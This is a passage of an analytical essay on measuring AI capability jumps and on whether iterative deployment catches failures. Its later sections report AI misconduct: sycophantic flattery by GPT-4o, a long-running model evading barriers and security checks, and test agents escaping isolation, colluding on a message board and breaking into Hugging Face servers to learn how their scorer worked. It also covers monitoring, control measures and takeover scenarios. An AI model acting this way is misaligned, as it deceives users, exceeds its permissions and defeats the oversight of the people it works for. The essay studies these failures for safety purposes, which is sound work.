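The index covers only what existing benchmarks test, and the score can depend on how long the model is allowed to think before answering. Because the index measures success at tasks, two coding assistants could have the same score even if only one deletes files without asking.

### Time horizon

Time horizon measures a model's capability by how long tasks take people. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though the model itself may need much more or much less time.

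In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer that releases a model every six months more than triples the horizon each time, and few people would consider that a small change in an employee's responsibilities.

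The unit is easier to grasp than a point on an index, but it is less reliable than it seems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain, because METR often has only a few successful attempts to average. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would lengthen the horizons by 28 to 47%.

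Time horizon also leaves out most work that isn't software or has no checkable answer. The 50% threshold doesn't measure how a model fails in the other half of its attempts. One model might stop and report that it is stuck, while another with the same horizon might present broken work as finished.

### Calendar time

The gap between release dates is the simplest measure and requires no testing. People also use it to interpret the other scales. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) converts a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between two Anthropic models into three weeks of progress, based on a trend of 29 points a year. The conversion depends on estimating the trend accurately, since the same gap would equal six weeks if the trend were half as steep.

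Calendar time alone is a poor guide to the size of a step. Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 came less than a year apart, and Mowshowitz calls the fall in loss between them a huge leap. The time between releases does measure how long a model can be observed before the next one arrives, which a developer also needs to know. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch index for roughly a year, but no later model has led for much more than three months. People now have much less time than in 2023 to study the best available model before another overtakes it.

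### Gregory Lewis on unequal intervals

A developer could collect all five measurements and still not know whether a step was small. The researcher Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. On a thermometer, which does have them, warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as warming from 60 to 70. Exam marks lack equal intervals because the last ten may require far more skill than the first ten. They show who did better, but not how much more skilled that person is.

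Lewis argues that the Epoch index has this problem too, even though it places models and benchmarks on one scale, because the spacing between models depends on the S-shaped curve the index uses. That curve treats an improvement from 27% to 50% as equal to one from 50% to 73%, and other curves that fit the data about as well would space the models differently. He considers this a fairly minor fault because the broad picture would stay the same.

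He is more worried about the benchmarks, which people design to tell current models apart. If progress slowed and test designers responded with benchmarks that detected ever finer differences, the index could keep rising at the same rate. The statistical method can separate changes in the models from changes in the tests only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. Changes in loss are even harder to interpret because the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach, is unknown. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3.

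A model's time horizon grows roughly exponentially with its score on METR's tasks, so the gradual line of the index and the steep curve of the horizon show nearly the same progress on different scales. If hours were the right unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before Opus 4.5.

Lewis seems to be right, which is a problem for any policy of taking small steps, because "a small increment" then has no fixed meaning. It also weakens the appeal to a "continuous" world, because whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the choice of axis.

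A scale without equal intervals can still be useful, because it can rank some steps. If model B scores above model A, and C scores above B, then going straight from A to C is a larger step than going only to B, whatever the units. But the order of the scores isn't enough to tell whether a step from 130 to 133 is larger than one from 142 to 144, because neither step contains the other. That comparison requires assuming that the size of a point changes only gradually along the scale, so that a point means about the same thing at 133 as at 142. This is plausible for neighbouring generations of models, but much less so between GPT-3.5 and a model from 2026.

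A scale can also show a sudden change of pace. If somebody smoothly stretches some parts of the loss axis on OpenAI's chart and compresses others, the slopes just before and just after the bend are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. METR's finding that loss began to fall several times faster therefore doesn't depend on loss having equal intervals. The exact ratio is less certain, because METR fitted its lines over months and years rather than at a single point. Similarly, the horizons in ErnestScribbler's results may be wrong by a factor of two, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

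This still gives a cautious developer much of what it needs, but which steps are flagged depends on the scale it watches. Epoch found that the best index score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026 the slope of the loss trend changed, but the index showed no such change. A developer watching only one scale would have missed one of these changes, so it is safer to treat a step as unusual if it stands out on any of the scales, and to accept some false alarms.

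The comparison should also stay within one company's models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's show a similar one only in late 2025. If Anthropic had used an index of the best model from any company, it would have seen an acceleration that had not yet happened in its own models.

A step is still judged unusual only by comparison with earlier steps. If a developer has been taking steps too large for anyone to learn from, another step of the same size will not look unusual.

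## Whether a small step in training gives a small change in behaviour

A developer can keep its next model close to the last one on a chosen scale, but Premise 1, the small-step assumption, also requires the two models to behave alike. No single scale can show whether they do, because a model can improve gradually in one respect and abruptly in another.

### Four kinds of continuity

People who call AI progress continuous may mean any of four things:

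- **Inputs:** the computing power, data and research effort behind each model rise gradually.
- **Average capability:** a broad score, such as a capability index, rises gradually.
- **Particular behaviours:** each separate skill or habit changes gradually.
- **Consequences:** the effects of models on the world change gradually.

Average capability can jump even when inputs grow steadily. A laboratory might add 10% to its computing power and staff every year, and in one of those years discover a much better training method. That year's model would improve far more than the extra computing power and staff could explain.

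A small rise in an average score can hide a large gain in one skill. Suppose a company averages a model's scores on 100 tests, each marked out of 100, and its new model goes from 0 to 100 on one test while staying the same on the rest. The average rises by only one point, even if that test measures a dangerous skill such as breaking into a hospital's network.

The consequences of an AI system's behaviour can change abruptly even when the behaviour itself barely changes. A firm has little reason to use a translation system that costs slightly more than its translators, but it may replace all of them once the system costs slightly less.

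Developers can plan the inputs to training and can often forecast average capability. They have the least control over whether particular behaviours and the consequences of AI change gradually. The argument for small steps depends most on gradual change in these two, because filters guard against particular behaviours and people worry about AI's consequences.

### DeepMind's "approximate continuity"

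Google DeepMind's safety plan explicitly relies on the assumption that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly and predictably as computing power, research effort and data increase, without large jumps relative to those inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this "approximate continuity".

DeepMind assumes that capability grows continuously with research effort, but not necessarily with time. If AI systems took over AI research, capability might rise sharply within months, but DeepMind would still count the progress as continuous because research effort would have risen sharply too. It expects that people would by then also need AI to help with safety work, so the effort available for studying the new capabilities would grow along with them.

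If the assumption holds, DeepMind can prepare for the capabilities it can foresee instead of for arbitrarily powerful systems. It can extrapolate trends and build defences before they are needed. For example, it can improve its detection of misuse before models become good at hacking, or strengthen test environments before a model could copy its own parameters out of them. Iterative deployment helps the company choose which trends to extrapolate, because users are likely to discover skills it missed.

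DeepMind can tolerate sudden improvements if they are rare enough for the company to deal with each at reasonable expense and affect a narrow skill rather than everything at once. They also should not take a model from completely incapable to reliably capable at a task in one jump. DeepMind reasons that the worst harms require long, complicated plans, so a model that suddenly excels at one part will probably get stuck on another.

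Katja Grace and colleagues searched the history of other technologies for sudden leaps in things that people were trying hard to improve. They found several leaps worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but Grace judged a leap of that kind in AI fairly unlikely. A large research effort usually divides into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one is diluted by slower progress on the others.

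One group of researchers predicted an AI model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that the model itself took. Another study extrapolated broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 points. Scores on single tasks were less regular, but they seldom jumped straight from chance to above 90%. In each of DeepMind's two examples of such a jump, training used roughly ten times more computing power.

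This is better evidence for continuity of average capability than for premise 1. An error of 20 points could be the difference between a model that usually fails and one that usually succeeds. The assumption is also hard to refute, because nobody has a good measure of research effort, so almost any jump can be attributed to an unmeasured increase in it. DeepMind accepts that a radically different training method could cause a real discontinuity, but thinks this is unlikely.

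Behaviour can also change sharply without any new training. DeepMind warns that someone outside the company might make a released model much more capable by finding a new way to prompt it or connect it to other software. Every user could then have access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were already arguing about sudden jumps in particular skills. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, when they suddenly did well.

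Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. The tests gave credit only for a perfect answer or for choosing the right option. When the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

Multi-step tasks show how this happens. If a task has n steps, a model completes each with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole attempt, then:

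chance of completing the task = pⁿ

For a task of ten steps:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A tester who ran the task ten times would probably see the 70% model fail every time and the 95% model succeed about six times. One extra percentage point per step also has a larger effect as p rises, adding about a fiftieth of a percentage point to the chance of completing the task when p is near 50% and about six points when p is near 95%.

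Something similar happened on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, divided the attack into 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts.

The formula fits this case only roughly. If the steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, those averages would imply success rates of about 95.3% and 97.6% per step. Opus 4.6 would then have finished about 21% of its attempts and Mythos Preview about 46%, but both finished less often. Some of the later steps may be harder, though ten attempts per model are too few to prove much.

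Sudden jumps can still be harmful if Schaeffer's explanation is right because, as DeepMind acknowledges, people often care about the all-or-nothing result. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps may get nothing, while one who completes all 32 gains control of the network. DeepMind also suspects that the explanation relies partly on hindsight, since researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen a jump and know what to look for.

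The smooth measure is still useful if a developer finds it in time. A developer that tracked success on each step of an attack would have seen progress towards the 80% model, while one that tracked only finished attacks would have seen almost none. Frequent small steps between models also help, because even a smooth curve can look like a sudden jump when a researcher has only five models spread over a very wide range of computing power.

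### Why loss does not predict test scores well

Pretraining loss falls regularly enough for developers to forecast it, yet test scores are much harder to predict. In *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for where the regularity disappears. Using five families of fairly small models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute.

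The researchers first scored the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, which is close to what pretraining improves. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, this score followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they then compared the correct answer's probability with those of the other options, the score followed compute that closely for only about 40% of the questions. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

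A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 5%, a plausible wrong answer 3%, and the other options almost nothing. It picks the correct answer. A larger model gives the correct answer 20% and the same wrong answer 30%, so it gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the correct answer is much lower, at 1.6 instead of 3.0.

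Partial credit did not solve this problem. The Brier score, a continuous measure used in the 2023 reply to smooth out jumps on multiple-choice tests, followed compute no more closely than the comparison of probabilities did. Schaeffer and colleagues think researchers may also be able to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers. That seems feasible for a test with four options, but it would be much harder for an agent with a computer, since nobody can list every wrong action the agent might take.

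Averaging over dozens of benchmarks gives clearer trends, probably because many of the fluctuations on individual benchmarks cancel out. So a developer may be able to forecast a model's overall performance quite well without knowing which questions it will get right or which forbidden actions it will take.

Forecasts that extrapolate from past scores rather than loss have also been wrong recently. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI cut its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and newer models, including Mythos Preview, then exceeded its projections.

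### Average capability: a steady line and a jump

AI capabilities have improved steadily for long stretches since 2023, with at least one break in the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration: Epoch's capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

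The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual programming problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests the reason is that developers had not trained models for such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare with. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Skills that are harder to check automatically may have improved more steadily.

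This doesn't clearly refute DeepMind's assumption, because several inputs changed together around the time of the break. Developers were using more reinforcement learning and letting models do more computation before answering. The break is a bigger problem for premise 1, because average capability jumped when the training method changed, which is also when lessons from older models are least likely to hold.

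Anthropic announced two models within nine days in April 2026 that provide evidence on both sides. The first was Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public, and the second was Claude Opus 4.7. The company drew a straight line through the scores of its eight earlier leading models on its own capability index, which had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the line, within the normal error. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, which put it roughly five months ahead of the trend.

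The size of the Mythos jump is uncertain. In the model's system card, a detailed report on its testing, Anthropic calculated that progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the faster trend began. Most of the available benchmarks were too easy for the model, so its score had wide error bars. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it kept the details secret. If that is right, steady effort produced an unusually good result, as in the example of the laboratory that finds a better training method.

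Later models make it harder to dismiss Mythos Preview as a fluke. Claude Opus 4.8 was back on the earlier trend line, but in July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was above it. Opus 5 scored 162.1, close to Claude Mythos 5's 161.3. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further acceleration.

### Hacking: small averages, large differences

AI models' hacking ability has recently changed less smoothly than their average capability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead.

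Opus 5's average score on a test of hacking ability was less than double Opus 4.8's, but it produced about fifty times as many complete attacks. Anthropic tested the models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The benchmark, ExploitBench, divides the work of turning a flaw into a usable attack into 16 smaller achievements. When testers encouraged the models to keep trying, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 achievements and Opus 5 averaged 10.14. Across all attempts, Opus 4.8 produced 2 complete attacks and Opus 5 produced 99.

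Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also differed in another test, on widely used open-source software, despite having nearly equal index scores. Each got at least partway to an attack on about 80% of its targets, but Mythos 5 took full control of the program 13 times and Opus 5 only 4 times. No one could have predicted that difference from the index scores alone.

The sharpest change so far was on Zero Energy, a network AISI built after Mythos Preview had beaten The Last Ones. AISI gave it stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that it completed 11 runs because an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. AISI had expected the network to hold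 out "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Eleven successes in a row don't prove a 100% success rate either, because a model that succeeded 76% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. Still, a rise from no successes to 76% would be very large.

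Other tests of the same two models showed a more gradual improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any in the hardest category. These scores suggest that GPT-6 Astra was much better at many parts of hacking, and Zero Energy may have happened to require a level of skill that it had reached and GPT-5.6 Sol had not.

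But gradual improvement on other tasks is little comfort to someone defending a network like Zero Energy. AISI compared two OpenAI models, and the later one could apparently do that task reliably when the earlier one could not do it at all. This is the kind of surprise DeepMind hoped to avoid. The sudden improvement at least occurred only on some tasks, which fits DeepMind's expectation that other weaknesses will often limit what a model can do, but this time they did not stop the model from completing a whole attack.

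### Chimpanzees, humans and thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think gradual progress offers little protection even if it continues. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* argues that intelligence probably has threshold effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence involved no sudden break but was quick by evolutionary standards, and the industrial revolution was much quicker. Both happened too fast for other animals to adapt in any meaningful way.

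Yudkowsky and Soares accept that inputs, and perhaps every measurable skill, change gradually, but they expect the consequences to be abrupt. A model slightly better than its predecessor might be just good enough to discover better AI designs, which could soon lead to large numbers of systems far more capable than people. Smooth curves on a capability index are therefore weak evidence against their argument.

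Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual transition, answered the chimpanzee comparison in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so they were much worse at both than they might have been. When evolution began to favour related skills in human ancestors, a fairly modest change brought an enormous improvement. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model useful, so before anyone builds a system that transforms the economy, somebody should already have built a slightly worse one that has a large effect. Christiano still expected rapid change, with the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubled in one.

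DeepMind agrees that thresholds exist but expects their effects to be small. For example, asking a model to reason step by step helps only once the model is large enough. But average performance with step-by-step reasoning improves smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is just the size at which it overtakes answering directly. Many other technologies also have thresholds, yet sudden leaps in them are rare.

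Christiano's reply seems strong for abilities that developers want and measure, because companies have good reason to build and sell the slightly worse version first. It is weaker for abilities that are by-products. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks, and attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvement. In that respect, the skill is closer to the chimpanzee case, in which nothing had selected for the ability that turned out to matter.

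But by then Anthropic had already seen even stronger hacking from Mythos 5. It gave Opus 5 nearly the same filter it had built for Claude Fable 5, its most capable publicly available model, and relaxed the filter only to let customers look for flaws in source code. Anthropic could reuse the filter because it had a similar model to learn from, which it had lacked when Mythos Preview jumped ahead of the trend in April.

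## What real use reveals that testing does not

A developer with no similar model to learn from has to find out what its safeguards must stop, either by testing before release or by seeing what happens afterwards. Premise 3 requires people to notice and understand a failure before the next model arrives, and premise 4 requires their correction to work on that model. Real use makes failures easier to notice mainly because there is so much more of it than testing.

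### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails badly once in every 100,000 sessions. If p is the chance of failure in one session and a developer runs n tests, then:

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails in one of every 100,000 sessions on average, 10,000 tests have about a 10% chance of revealing the failure, while 10 million real sessions would produce about 100 failures. The developer would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure before release. Passing 10,000 tests without a failure is fairly weak evidence of safety, because a model that fails 3 times in 10,000 would still pass them all about one time in twenty. That model would fail about 3,000 times in 10 million sessions.

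The 10% figure holds only if sessions are independent. If the failure happens only when some online service is down, and the developer runs all the tests on an afternoon when the service is up, 10,000 tests reveal no more than one would. The figure of 100 failures is an average, so it doesn't depend on independence, but the failures might all happen on the same day. The calculation also holds only if testers use the model as the public will.

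Someone also has to recognise the failure. If one affected user in fifty complains, 100 failures produce two complaints, which a company could easily overlook. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to search for failures that nobody reported. The models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in such conversations, and some of its faults seemed impossible for users to notice. This method would miss a failure that leaves the user happy.

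Developers can also get more information from each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. A query that produces no harmful answer on the first try may produce one on the five-hundredth. The researchers therefore estimate each query's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to larger numbers of queries. They assume that −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

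For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries works 0.1% of the time and the riskiest of 1,000 works 1% of the time. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 should work about 5% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but not to certify that a model is safe. The method also requires the developer to know which behaviour to look for and to have test queries that resemble real ones.

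### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

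This failure was not rare. If even one conversation in ten had contained obvious flattery, 100 test conversations would almost certainly have included some. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of real users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users seemed to like it, as one would expect with flattery, and a larger trial with the same measure would probably have produced the same result.

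Some of the experts who try out new models by hand thought the behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for this kind of flattery, which it calls sycophancy, and it launched the update because the ratings were good. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a harsher *New York Times* account, in which the team responsible for the model's tone warned against the release and managers approved it to increase engagement.

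OpenAI watched the feedback for two days and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the ratings were good.

The rollback fixed only part of the problem, because it restored the March version, which The Decoder reports was also sycophantic. There were signs of this in March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

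OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying customers wanted it. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The customers may have missed GPT-4o's style rather than its flattery, but a company will find it harder to keep a correction in place if people prefer the uncorrected model.

OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It could hardly have learned this in a laboratory. But it could have caught the model's flattery before release, because its published rules already discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model.

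The update was also a larger step than OpenAI intended. The company had expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI began limited internal use of a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its persistence led to some unwanted behaviour.

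In one case, OpenAI told the model to post the results of an experiment only in the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It spent an hour finding a way past the barrier that should have stopped it. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check that blocked it.

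OpenAI credits limited access and monitoring for the discovery. Its existing tests had missed the behaviour, partly because it had written them for models that work for shorter periods. Many safety controls also checked one action at a time, but a series of individually acceptable actions can have an unacceptable result.

The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and it added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. It then restored limited access.

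To check the fix, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It saw no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after access resumed.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gave no figures, the replays covered only situations it already knew about, and the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour. One of the supposedly minor misses was a command that would have shut down every program the model was allowed to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out.

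OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The case supports premise 3, since the company noticed a new kind of failure while few people were using the model, and gave up some useful work to deal with the failure. It supports premise 4 less strongly, because OpenAI judged its own fix and tested it on the same model, whereas premise 4 is about the next model.

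OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but people outside the company had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but if the information had been dangerous, OpenAI could not have undone the leak.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz praises the company for pausing and for publishing what it found. But he objects that the repair mostly catches the model's attempts to get around restrictions and does little to make it attempt this less often. He thinks iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who keeps patching symptoms is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI did retrain the model as well as monitor it. However, it reported how well the safeguards caught misbehaviour, and Mowshowitz's objection depends on how often the retrained model still attempts it.

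How much of this lesson needed deployment is also debatable. The GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation of the model's research ability. A safety test that ran for several hours and put a barrier between the model and its goal would probably have revealed the same persistence. The best argument for OpenAI's reading is that the company had little reason to write such a test, because earlier models had given up when blocked.

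### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators established that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

This case involved a test rather than a release. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work on tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

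OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

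Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

In its first statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been trying to steal solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours. They wrongly believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A developer acting on OpenAI's first explanation would have guarded the answers more closely, which would have done little to stop agents that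 already had them, so noticing the failure was not enough without understanding its cause.

OpenAI also had several chances to notice it earlier. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with details from Axios, METR and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
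| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents caused an outage | The security team fixed one flaw and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages |
| 7 July | None | OpenAI approved new tests, and agents were soon exchanging messages again |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
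| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and traced the attack to its own agents |

More than seven weeks passed between the first sign and the response that stopped the tests. By then, Hugging Face had itself detected and contained the attack.

OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly. It now requires automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has software tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff should pause the training or test unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

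OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitoring to detect this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may be generous. METR did not examine whether the repairs would work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs among the questions that the agreement with OpenAI left out.

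The investigation had other limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. METR now wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains.

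The attack is fairly strong evidence against relying on premise 4. OpenAI had built safeguards for its long-running model and had been using them for several weeks before it published its account on 20 July. It left them off during ExploitGym to measure what the models could do at full strength. Nobody knows whether the safeguards would have stopped the attack, but even a correction that works can fail to carry over if a developer does not apply it everywhere.

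According to OpenAI, the research model was also comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the step between them would have seemed small if judged by size alone.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning a failure serious enough to prompt action but mild enough to survive. On that reading, it supports premise 2. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concludes instead that developers need to slow down, because equally misaligned agents with greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

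Hardly any of the lessons required a release. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sent messages they were not supposed to send. Training sometimes rewarded the probing. OpenAI could have learned this from its own records. It could also have removed the tasks that no model had solved, or at least more closely watched the agents working on them.

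Collaboration on this scale would have been harder to find in an ordinary test. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message on the main board, so their sessions were far from independent. Ten thousand tests of one agent at a time might not have revealed any such collaboration.

But a larger test can itself be dangerous. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. Axios quotes him in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, which also reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model.

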